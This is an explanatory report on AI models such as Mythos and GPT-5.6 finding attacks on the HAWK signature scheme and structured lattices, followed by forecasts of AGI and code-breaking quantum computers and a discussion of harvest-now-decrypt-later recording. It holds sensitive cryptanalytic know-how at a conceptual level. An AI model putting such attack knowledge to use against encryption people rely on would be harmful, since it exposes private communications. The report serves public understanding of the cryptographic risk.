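Finding, developing and checking the HAWK attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. Several copies of Mythos worked together and had access to published research and mathematical software. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

The person supervising them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices. By Anthropic's account, the supervisor mostly advised on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checks. The more important human contribution came earlier, when van Gent and Pulles described what an attacker should look for and NIST asked researchers to examine the type of number system that HAWK uses. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, argues on the blog Cryptography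 Engineering that the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics and mainly applies known tools more thoroughly than people had. That makes the attack less impressive as mathematics but more worrying for other schemes, because published research contains many tools that nobody has fully applied.

An anonymous paper dated 17 July described another attack on HAWK. Hengyi Luo later identified himself as its author and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced the attack with little human guidance. The attack reduces the problem to about 3n/4 dimensions, or 385 for HAWK-512, so it is weaker than the one found by Anthropic's Mythos. Still, two models from different companies had found separate weaknesses within weeks in a scheme that had survived two years of expert review.

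In June, Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack, and they helped verify it. They could have restored the intended security by roughly doubling the key size, but that would have removed much of HAWK's advantage over other schemes. Changing the number system might also have worked, since some alternatives described in the technical paper avoid the attack. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published.

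### Equations with errors

The attack on HAWK does not carry over to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which depend on a different problem called learning with errors (LWE). In LWE, the attacker sees a list of equations that are all slightly wrong and has to find the secret numbers behind them.

Suppose the secret is (3, 5) and all sums wrap around at 17. The exact equations might be 2a + 4b = 9 and 7a + 2b = 14, which are easy to solve. If the owner instead publishes the answers as 10 and 13, each off by 1, solving the equations gives (7, 16), which is nothing like the secret. An attacker could still try every pair in this example, but real schemes have hundreds of unknowns, which makes trying every combination impractical. This is also a lattice problem, because the possible exact answers form a regular grid and the published answers are a point slightly off it.

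An unstructured scheme needs a separate row of random coefficients for each equation, so its keys are large. A structured scheme derives many rows from one. With n = 4, the row (a, b, c, d) also produces (−d, a, b, c), (−c, −d, a, b) and (−b, −c, −d, a). ML-KEM uses n = 256, so each block needs 256 numbers instead of 65,536. It combines these blocks in a k × k grid, where the rank k is 2, 3 or 4 depending on the security level.

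The shifting pattern comes from the same kind of rule as in HAWK, x^256 = −1. Ryan explains that until November, the most practical attacks ignored this structure and treated the lattice as an ordinary one. Anthropic's new algorithm uses the structure. It applies to certain structured-lattice problems in which the rank is small and n is a power of two, including some versions of LWE. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on LWE problems of this general kind. FN-DSA, another US signature standard in preparation, uses the same kind of lattice but is based on a different problem, NTRU. Ryan recommends reassessing the strength of all three.

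### The scaling calculation

The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. A polynomial cost, such as n³, has a fixed exponent. An exponential cost, such as 2^n, multiplies each time n increases by one. A quasi-polynomial cost lies in between, because its exponent grows, but only as fast as a power of the logarithm of n. CIRG, the group of cryptographers that reviewed the work, gives a running time that for a fixed rank has the form

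n^(c × log₂ n) = 2^(c × (log₂ n)²).

Here c is a constant that the formula for large n does not determine. For n = 256, log₂ n is 8 and its square is 64, so the number of operations is 2^(64c). If c is 1, that is 2^64, which would be alarming. If c is 16, it is 2^1024. Both values of c are only illustrations, but the result depends heavily on c, which the term "quasi-polynomial" does not specify.

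| n | Polynomial: n³ | Quasi-polynomial, c = 1 | Quasi-polynomial, c = 16 | Exponential: 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^24 | 2^64 | 2^1024 | 2^256 |
| 512 | 2^27 | 2^81 | 2^1296 | 2^512 |
| 4,096 | 2^36 | 2^144 | 2^2304 | 2^4096 |
| 65,536 | 2^48 | 2^256 | 2^4096 | 2^65536 |

An algorithm can be a major theoretical advance and still be useless against the keys people use. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the quasi-polynomial exponent by only about 27%, from 64c to 81c, while it doubles the exponential exponent. But with c = 16, the new method is much slower than the exponential method at n = 256, though it overtakes it before n reaches 2,048.

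CIRG estimates that the attack would be useless against ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Even against the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a 302-digit number, under assumptions that favour the attacker. By comparison, the best circuits for factoring an RSA-2048 number need about a billion Toffoli gates, or roughly 2^30.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA also gain security by increasing the number of components, or rank, while keeping n at 256, which the calculation above does not capture. The rank appears in the exponent of the work the attack requires, so c is fixed only as long as the rank is. If c grew with the square of the rank, for example, moving from rank 2 to rank 4 would raise an illustrative 2^1024 to 2^4096. The attack therefore scales poorly as designers add components, although it scales well as n grows. FN-DSA raises n from 512 to 1,024,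 so the scaling in n would matter more there if the attack applies to NTRU. CIRG's estimate does not cover FN-DSA.

Before the paper was public, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more pessimistic. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that the structured problems could no longer be assumed to be hard for quantum computers, and that "constants can be and very often are improved". Once the paper appeared, he added that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the resources needed for higher ranks. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes this update.

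The improvement would have to be very large. Starting from c = 16, a researcher would have to bring c down to 2 just to reach 2^128 operations, which is still impractical. That would cut the number of operations by a factor of 2^896, or about 10^270. Better circuits and error correction cut the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 about a thousandfold, but savings of that size would make almost no difference here. Only new mathematics that lowers the exponent could achieve a large enough reduction. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect a better attack in the near future, but leaves open whether it would make the standards easier to break. Anthropic tested the method and concluded that it could not become a practical threat, as Otto reports, though it also became somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run.

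### Unstructured lattices and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Anthropic's other three papers favour the slower alternative, encryption with unstructured lattices, and CIRG judges that they strengthen its theoretical foundation. Much of that foundation consists of proofs that anyone who could solve randomly chosen LWE problems could also solve hard problems on every lattice of a given size. A designer who relies on such a proof does not have to worry that random keys will be unusually easy to break. However, the proof does not show that the general lattice problems are hard, so the encryption could still fail if someone found a good enough algorithm for them.

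Anthropic also looked for other attacks. It reported none that improved on earlier quantum attacks on unstructured lattices, and none that improved on earlier attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. CIRG counts the findings as "meaningful evidence" in favor of unstructured schemes. The value of a failed search depends on how hard the searchers tried, and CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each.

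Other researchers made some theoretical progress with ordinary computers. Hu (2026) proves in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* that certain kinds of unstructured LWE can be solved in slightly less than exponential time. The exponent is proportional to n/ln(ln n) instead of n. The divisor is about 1.8 when n is 512 and 2.6 when n is a million, so the gain grows very slowly. Hu notes that the analysis does not directly apply to ML-KEM.

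A similar small gain against structured lattices came from the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that a logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. The puzzle gives a list of conditions, each met if at least one of three true-or-false statements holds, and asks whether all the conditions can be met at once. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. A faster method for 3-SAT can also speed up other problems if they can be rewritten compactly as 3-SAT puzzles. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation. These attacks run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time. They are unrelated to Anthropic's algorithm.

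Several proofs that particular lattice problems take exponential time had assumed the refuted hypothesis or a stronger version of it, so they no longer establish anything about running time. This has a limited effect on encryption, because the proofs mostly concerned finding the exact nearest or shortest vector, or coming very close to it, while encryption's security depends on looser approximations that the proofs did not cover.

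### What computers checked and what people checked

Anthropic released all four lattice papers with proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The computer check shows that the formal theorems follow from their assumptions. Number 10's blog post *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee each theorem means the same as the corresponding claim in the papers, so people have to compare the two. Green makes the same point about Lean proofs in general and adds that the comparison often takes an expert.

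Several members of CIRG had the drafts for two weeks before publication. Their statement of 30 November is an initial assessment of what the attack means for the standards. They estimated, with help from AI models, that the attack would need more than 2^1000 operations. This estimate is not one of the computer-checked theorems, but an error in it would have to be extraordinarily large to make the attack practical.

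The HAWK attack was easier to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether the recovered key signs messages. Another of Anthropic's July results can't be tested this way. Mythos improved the best attack on a weakened form of AES, with 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling, but nobody can run the attack because it requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. Mythos took about a week to find it, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Daniel Apon, a cryptographer who independently checked the HAWK result, has called for common rules on judging AI-generated attacks because there will be too many for human reviewers.

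### Chen's and Simon's claims

Researchers had claimed even stronger quantum attacks on lattices before, but those claims failed. In April 2024, Chen's *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE. Combined with earlier proofs, it would have found vectors in every n-dimensional lattice within a factor of about n^4.5 of the shortest. For n = 256 that factor is about 69 billion, so the algorithm would not have broken the standards directly. Other researchers found an error within days, and Chen withdrew the claim.

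Schneier (2024) noted in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* that researchers had spent decades attacking lattices with ordinary computers but much less time on quantum attacks. Lattices are repeating structures, and Shor's algorithm works by finding a hidden repetition. Schneier therefore expected more discoveries even though Chen's had failed, and his view has held up well.

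The next major claim came from Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services, whose 1994 quantum algorithm had inspired Shor's. *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) addresses a problem in which a quantum computer receives many states, each a superposition of two numbers, x and x + s. The difference s is the same in every state, but x varies at random. Measuring a state destroys one of its two numbers and gives the other, which reveals nothing about s on its own. The algorithm therefore has to make many states interfere to find s.

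Researchers had known since the early 2000s that an efficient solution would also solve important lattice problems. Wen and Zheng (2026) had recently strengthened the connection by proving that the structured problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA is as hard as a structured variant of Simon's problem. Unstructured lattices, the usual cautious choice, would have offered no protection because they would have been the most directly exposed.

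Apon and others soon found gaps in two of the supporting proofs, and Elena Kirshanova reported that an AI-assisted analysis had pointed to one of them. By 15 August, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had shown that the algorithm itself could not work. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), also from PostQuantum, explains their argument. Each state carries a random label that is needed to recover s, but Simon's algorithm uses only about the top third of it. An algorithm of this type can therefore guess the last bit of s barely better than chance. Its advantage shrinks roughly as 2^(−n/3), so the algorithm is either wrong or takes exponential time. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry published Lean code for this result too. Simon posted a revised paper in October, but the refutation still stands.

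Anthropic's claim is weaker than Chen's or Simon's because its algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial instead of polynomial time and covers only structured lattices. However, it came with a computer-checked proof, which neither of theirs had. Bai, Jangir and colleagues had already found a quasi-polynomial method for a problem related to Simon's in their 2025 paper, *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem*. Their method did not threaten encryption because it needs far more quantum states than anyone can extract from an LWE problem.

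### Weak designs or weaker assumptions

HAWK supports an optimistic reading, in which AI exposes bad designs before anyone depends on them. No company had built HAWK into its products, so none faced a costly problem. NIST runs public competitions to find bad designs early, and late failures are normal. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a fourth-round candidate in an earlier competition, in about an hour on a laptop. Green thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding such flaws, because the world is still choosing replacements for RSA and elliptic curves. AI can also help designers test their own work.

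The lattice papers fit this reading less well, since ML-KEM was already in wide use when they appeared. Designers knew that structure might help attackers and accepted the risk to get smaller keys. In 2022 Aaronson asked why they didn't accept larger keys instead, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. The new attack confirms that structure can help a quantum attacker a great deal, though it doesn't prove that the designers' choice was wrong in practice.

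On a more pessimistic reading, AI makes every public-key assumption less certain. Public-key encryption needs a problem that is hard for everyone except the holder of a secret. Green notes that people have found only a handful of these and that too few researchers have studied them to rule out better attacks. A long record of failed attacks is less reassuring now that a model can make a serious attempt for $100,000, work that used to take specialists months or years. In July the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen reported AI-assisted attacks that recovered challenge keys for McEliece, a scheme based on error-correcting codes rather than lattices.

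So far, though, AI has not weakened all assumptions equally. It halved the strength of HAWK and made structured lattices look weaker against quantum computers that are still far off, but it somewhat strengthened the evidence that mainstream unstructured lattices are secure. Full AES is still intact, and Green expects symmetric ciphers to hold up better because their designers can make them as messy as they like, with no need to leave a hidden way back for a private key. This pattern supports the optimistic reading for new designs, but the pessimistic reading is stronger for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, because replacing a widely used method takes years and a better attack could appear at any time.

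Both readings also depend on who finds a weakness first. Anthropic gave HAWK's designers more than a month's notice and sent drafts of the lattice papers to cryptographers and the US government. An intelligence agency with a comparable model would have good reason to keep a practical attack secret. If it did, public research would show only the flaws that someone chose to disclose.

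## When AGI and a code-breaking quantum computer are expected, and in which order

Anthropic's lattice attack and the circuits for breaking RSA and elliptic curves require a quantum computer that nobody has built, whereas AI already finds weaknesses in encryption while running on ordinary chips. The Cipher Brief's *Artificial Intelligence, Quantum Computing, and the Future of Digital Security* (2026) discusses the two technologies together but calls quantum computing "not nearly as mature" as AI. AGI is a much harder target than today's AI, however, so either milestone could come first. Forecasters have made many predictions for each, but these concern different events, and the order they imply depends mostly on which AGI forecast one accepts.

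### Quantum hardware and the builders' plans

Google's Willow chip has 105 physical qubits, and a distance-7 logical qubit on it lasted more than twice as long as the best physical one. Quantinuum's Helios, introduced in November 2025, encoded 48 error-corrected logical qubits in 98 trapped ions. Two ions per logical qubit give far too little protection against errors to factor an RSA-2048 number. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, estimates that breaking the elliptic-curve cryptography both use would take 1,200 to 2,330 logical qubits, at least 25 times as many as Helios encoded.

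In its June 2025 road map, IBM promised a machine called Starling for 2029, with 200 logical qubits and 100 million operations per program. A successor, Blue Jay, would follow in 2033 with 2,000 logical qubits and a billion operations. Starling would have too few qubits for any of the attacks described earlier. Blue Jay could probably run the adapted competition circuit and break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. It would fall slightly short of breaking RSA-2048, because the most gate-efficient circuit for that needs more than 2,400 logical qubits. IonQ's plan from the same month was more ambitious, with two million physical qubits by 2030.

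Companies write road maps partly for investors, and the road maps don't include the probability of failure. The US defence research agency DARPA checks such plans independently through its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative. Its reviewers examine whether any company can build, by 2033, a quantum computer whose results are worth more than it costs to run. By November 2025 they had moved several companies, including IBM and Quantinuum, into a second stage, which examines their research plans for a year. Passing DARPA's review would be better evidence than a road map, but a machine could meet its standard through chemistry calculations and still be too small to break encryption.

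By physical qubit count alone, neutral-atom machines look closest to being able to break encryption. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* compares the largest arrays of atoms with the lowest estimate of the qubits needed for an attack, which is 10,000 and comes from the Californian company Oratomic. A team at the California Institute of Technology held about 6,100 atoms in one array in 2025. The remaining gap is far larger than the difference between these two numbers, because running millions of accurate operations on atoms is much harder than holding them in place.

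### Forecasts for a code-breaking machine

The longest-running expert survey comes from the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, and the security company evolutionQ. For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, published in March 2026, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts how likely someone was to build a quantum computer able to factor an RSA-2048 number in under 24 hours. The average answer was 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen.

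Respondents chose probability ranges, such as 30–70%, rather than exact figures. The lower average, 28%, uses the bottom of each range, and the higher one, 49%, uses the top, so the gap between them reflects the width of the ranges. Disagreement among the experts was larger than that gap. Marin Ivezic (2026), in an article also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, reports that six of the 26 put the ten-year chance above 70%, while seven put it at 5% or less. The experts mostly agreed about the twenty-year chance, which 92% put at 50% or more.

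A year earlier, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) put the higher ten-year average at 34% and the lower one at 19%. Ivezic warns that with so few respondents, two or three people changing their answers could move the averages noticeably, but that cannot explain a 15-point rise in the higher one. Each person who moves up to the 30–70% range from the one below raises the higher average by 40/26, or about 1.5 points, so the rise would take about ten such moves. A change in who answered could explain more of it. The sample shrank from 32 to 26, and if the six missing people had all chosen ranges that ended at 5%, their absence alone would have raised the average from 34% to about 41%.

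The survey also has gaps. None of the respondents was based in China, although they named it as the most likely challenger to North America within five years. Most of the 22 who answered a question about secret research thought such research could shift the timeline by two years or more. The experts answered before the designs with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits appeared, and the survey has no question about elliptic-curve keys, which a smaller machine could break.

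Other forecasts fall mostly in the 2030s. In June 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus's *When will a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm (or a similar one)* was March 2035. That question is about the first factoring of an RSA challenge number, which is an easier milestone than breaking a key in use because the smallest of those numbers has only 330 bits. In February 2026, traders on Manifold's *In what year will a quantum computer factor the RSA-2048 challenge number?* gave a 32% chance of success by the end of 2034 and 58% by the end of 2039, though they use play money and few took part. The cryptographer Bernstein (2026) recalled estimating in 2023 that there was a 50% chance of a secret machine breaking RSA-2048 by 2029 and a 50% chance of a public one doing so by 2032.

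Shaw's *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface*, a report by the analyst firm GQI, gives 2032 as the most likely year for a quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, and three years from now as a reasonable worst case. The company Project Eleven uses 2033 as its baseline. Forrester's *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely* forecasts that code-breaking will also arrive by 2030.

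### Who gains from an early date

Many of these forecasters earn money from the fear of quantum computers. The conflict-of-interest declaration in the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that evolutionQ sells products and services that protect against them. Ivezic runs a quantum-security consultancy, Project Eleven works to protect digital assets from quantum attack, and GQI and Forrester sell analysis. Hardware companies benefit from early dates, which help them raise money. *Two Clocks*, published by Arqit, which itself sells quantum-safe encryption, notes that the 10,000-qubit estimate came from a company that had raised $300 million on the strength of its thesis and withheld key details.

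The expert survey is worth taking seriously despite evolutionQ's commercial interest in the result, because its respondents included Peter Shor, Daniel Gottesman and Ignacio Cirac, whose reputations don't depend on evolutionQ's sales. The German information-security agency, which has no product to sell, expects a code-breaking machine within fifteen years and thinks newer error-correcting codes might bring this down to ten. BriefGlance's *Quantum Threat Looms as Cryptographic Readiness Lags* reports that 54% of US cybersecurity practitioners expect a machine that can break RSA and elliptic curves within five years, but there is less reason to rely on this survey because few people in that job have first-hand knowledge of quantum hardware.

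### AGI forecasts and their definitions

AI has advanced very quickly in 2026. It solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, and by then had scored 94% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. It has also begun to speed up its own development. In August, Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, according to company figures cited in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). The evaluation group METR spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

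Forecasters disagree about how far away AGI is, and they do not all mean the same thing by it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed the largest recent panel in April and May, including superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on earlier forecasting questions). On Metaculus, the median forecast for the "first general AI system" was November 2030 as of July 2026. Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo also contributed to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which gives the shortest timeline cited here.

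| Forecaster | What would have to exist | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Commercial AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| The same, superforecasters | As above | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
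| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes a Turing test, a robotics test and tests of knowledge and programming | Median November 2030 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

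The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave that an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. Multiplying these gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the overall median falls later, in the 2050s. These figures are approximate because the panel's medians for separate questions may not fit together exactly. The panel also required most of its members to agree that AGI exists, which could add a delay.

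Metaculus's criteria for AGI include robotics, which the definition used here does not require. That makes its test harder than the panel's in one respect, but it does not require AI to outperform professionals in every occupation. Longterm Wiki, which lists these criteria, cautions that a system could meet them all and still be unable to replace human workers. The Metaculus median has also been unstable. In a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, it was September 2032, almost two years later than the July median.

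Forecasters' dates differ because they disagree about whether AI research can speed itself up without more computer chips. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that better AI will use the same chips more efficiently to develop still better AI, in a loop that continues for many rounds before it runs out. Erdil accepts that this could happen but puts the chance of it happening within three years at only 10–20%. Patel changed sides after watching AI solve one mathematical problem after another, because much AI research also lets a computer test many ideas and keep the ones that succeed. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that AI will soon do the engineering superbly but doubts that this will turn the models into a different kind of system.

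### How past forecasts have fared

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. Experts were closer but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen. Todd had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and AI reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

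Broad claims about AI replacing people have a different record. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks a dozen of the most attention-grabbing predictions. By August, five had come due and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A few claims made to attract attention are a poor sample, but forecasters who were not seeking attention have also been too early. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median Metaculus forecast of January 2026 for a weaker form of AGI. By July 2026, that median had moved to September 2027.

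So forecasters have underestimated AI on tests with a clear score and sometimes overestimated how soon one system would do everything. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted by *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025. They later revised the figure to about 75%. Todd's results are a good reason to move the panel's date earlier, especially as its members answered before the mathematical results of the autumn. They don't justify moving it all the way to 2030, because AGI would have to do the hardest occupations as well as those that are easiest to test.

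Nobody can yet score the quantum surveys in the same way, because the ten-year forecasts in the first one, from 2019, will not come due until 2029. The estimates have risen in every recent edition. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary* gives the higher ten-year average as 27% in 2022 and 31% in 2023, and it then rose to 34% and 49%. Repeated revisions in the same direction can mean that forecasters are reacting too slowly, but some of the rise is automatic because each year's ten-year window ends a year later. The surveys of 2019 to 2021 had also given higher chances for the mid-2030s than the ones that followed, a dip that Mosca and Piani attribute to tighter funding and paused research during the pandemic. On Metaculus, the median date for factoring an RSA number was May 2039 in December 2024, and by June 2025 it had moved four years earlier.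 Gidney's million-qubit estimate appeared between those dates.

One short-term quantum forecast points the other way. In April 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will a quantum computer factor a 6-bit number before 2026?* gave an 89% chance that a quantum computer would factor a number above 31 without using a circuit simplified in advance. The question was still open in May 2026, when Manifold showed a 51% chance and a deadline at the end of the year. This is weak evidence about code-breaking, since builders have little reason to factor tiny numbers when they could improve error correction. But it shows that people can be too optimistic about hardware even while estimates of what an attack needs are falling.

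### The chance of both by 2035

Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and a code-breaking quantum computer has a 40% chance. The chance that both arrive by then could be anywhere from 0% to 40%, depending on how the two are related. It is 40% if the quantum computer arrives only in futures where AGI does too, and 0% if the two never arrive in the same future, which is possible because 50% and 40% add up to less than 100%. If they are independent, meaning that learning whether one arrives doesn't change the probability of the other, it is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

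If two events have probabilities p and q, the chance that both happen is at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q. The forecasts above give a wide range of results. The expert survey gives a 28–49% chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years, or roughly by the end of 2035. For AGI by then, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implies about 15%, and the Metaculus forecast implies about 70%, since a quarter of its probability falls after October 2036.

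| AGI by 2035 | Code-breaking machine by 2035 | Lowest chance of both | If independent | Highest chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 28% | 0% | 4% | 15% |
| 15% | 49% | 0% | 7% | 15% |
| 70% | 28% | 0% | 20% | 28% |
| 70% | 49% | 19% | 34% | 49% |

The choice of AGI forecast matters more here than the choice of quantum forecast. Even the highest figures are only for both technologies existing by 2035, which could mean that AGI arrives in 2027 and a code-breaking quantum computer in 2035.

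None of these surveys and markets includes a question on the probability of both. A useful question would be how likely a code-breaking machine is by 2035 if AGI arrives by 2030, and if it does not. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions like these among the remaining challenges.

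### Why the dates depend on each other

AGI could speed up quantum engineering. One expert in SecurityWeek's *Cyber Insights 2026* suggests that AI might hasten the development of quantum computers by improving error correction, which it has already begun to do. In a hypothetical example, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, and the chance of a code-breaking machine by then is 60% with AGI and 20% without it. The machine's overall chance is then 40%. The chance of both is 30% (0.5 × 0.6), compared with 20% (0.5 × 0.4) if the two were independent.

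How much AGI speeds up work on a code-breaking quantum computer depends on when AGI arrives. Suppose engineers would finish the machine at the end of 2038 without AGI, and that half of the remaining time at any point goes to fabrication, cooling and assembly that AI cannot shorten. If AGI arrives at the end of 2030, it can cut the remaining eight years to four, so the machine is ready at the end of 2034 at the earliest. If AGI arrives at the end of 2033, it can cut the remaining five years to two and a half, so the machine is not ready until at least mid-2036. An AGI that could also run factories better would save more time. Quantum computers will probably do little to speed up AGI, since no known path to AGI needs quantum hardware.

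Some of the experts who gave 28–49% may already have allowed for faster research with AI. In that case, raising their figure because AGI seems near would count the same effect twice.

The risk of a shared shock also links the two arrival dates, even if neither technology affects the other. Both need investors, advanced factories and international supply chains, all of which a major war or a funding collapse could damage. Suppose such a shock has a 20% chance of happening and would cut the chance of AGI by 2035 to 10% and that of a code-breaking machine to 5%. To keep the overall chances at 50% and 40%, the chances without a shock must be 60% and about 49%. If the two are otherwise independent, the chance of both is then 23.5% instead of 20%, because a shock makes both less likely and its absence makes both more likely.

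Other events would push the dates apart. Lifland and colleagues urge AI companies to pause or slow down before AI takes over their research, and another researcher, interviewed in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), wants a pause in algorithmic progress. A pause would delay AGI but have little effect on quantum hardware. A war might have a similar effect if a government cut commercial AI spending but protected a code-breaking programme.

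### Three orders of arrival

A rough calculation shows how the order depends on the AGI forecast. Give the code-breaking machine a 10% chance by the end of 2030, a 30% chance between 2031 and 2035, and 60% for later or never. The first figure is a little below the 14% that the 2024 survey gave for five years on its higher reading. An AGI forecast close to Metaculus would be 50%, 20% and 30% for the same periods, and one close to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would be 4%, 11% and 85%. If the dates are independent, the results are:

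| Outcome | AGI forecast close to Metaculus | AGI forecast close to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in an earlier period | 57% | 10% |
| Code-breaking machine in an earlier period | 14% | 35% |
| Both in the same period | 11% | 4% |
| Neither by the end of 2035 | 18% | 51% |

Most recent individual forecasts put AGI first. Patel expects it by 2030, while IBM does not plan to have a quantum computer large enough to break elliptic-curve encryption until 2033. Todd's scoring also favours this order, because the forecasters with the latest AGI dates belong to groups that have underestimated the pace of AI progress. If AGI does come first, it could help programmers find and replace old encryption before a quantum computer can break it, and governments could meet migration deadlines that now look difficult. But AGI could also look for mathematical weaknesses in the replacements, and if it found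 an attack that runs on ordinary computers, attackers would not need a quantum computer.

The case for a quantum computer coming first rests on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation, and the quantum experts' view that a code-breaking machine is more likely than not within fifteen years. A long pause in AI development would strengthen that case. If the quantum computer did come first, people would have to replace the world's encryption with the help of AI much like today's. However, the first machine would probably be slow. At Alice & Bob's estimate of 3.14 days per key, one machine running continuously could factor about 116 RSA-2048 keys a year. Its owner would have to choose targets carefully, and most users would be in little immediate danger.

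AGI and a code-breaking quantum computer could arrive close together by coincidence, as in the 11% and 4% above, or because AGI speeds up the quantum computer's development. This second route is more plausible if AGI comes around 2030, when quantum engineers may already have the main components and need help combining them. It would leave the least time to adapt. It would also make the quantum computer more useful, because an AGI could pick the most valuable keys to break and read everything they unlock. Victims might not know whether an enemy had broken their encryption with a quantum computer, found a flaw in the mathematics, or used AI to break into a computer and copy the messages.

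The public may also learn of the two in a different order from the one in which they were built. The Forecasting Research Institute counts only AI that is for sale, so a company could use an AGI internally for months before it met that definition. The delay could be longer for quantum computers, since a government that can read its rivals' messages has a strong reason to keep that secret. In Bernstein's estimates, a secret machine comes three years before a public one.

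## Recorded traffic and the move to quantum-resistant encryption

A state can record a rival's encrypted messages now, store them, and decrypt them once it has a quantum computer that can break the encryption. Security officials call this "harvest now, decrypt later". A machine built in 2035 could therefore expose a message sent in 2026.

### Recording now and decrypting later

Someone who taps a cable can record both the opening exchange, in which a browser and a website agree on a symmetric key, and the encrypted traffic that follows. A code-breaking quantum computer could later work out the key from the exchange.

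Apart from the quantum step, the attack is routine, as Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*. They recorded connections over four common protocols and simulated only the quantum step, by altering the software to log the private values that a quantum computer would have to find. They then used those values and the recordings to rebuild the keys and read the messages.

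A large state can afford to store a small share of internet traffic. Encrypted data look random, so an agency can't compress them, and it has to keep the opening exchange of each connection in full because the keys depend on every byte of it. Blanco-Romero and colleagues estimate that storing 1% of a year's internet traffic at cloud prices costs about $1.1 billion a year. Storing the whole year's traffic would cost $107 billion, roughly what the United States spends on all its intelligence agencies, so even a rich state has to choose what to keep. Tape is cheaper. At $5.25 a terabyte, the tape for that 1% would cost about $460 million, and it can last more than fifty years. These figures exclude the cost of intercepting the traffic.

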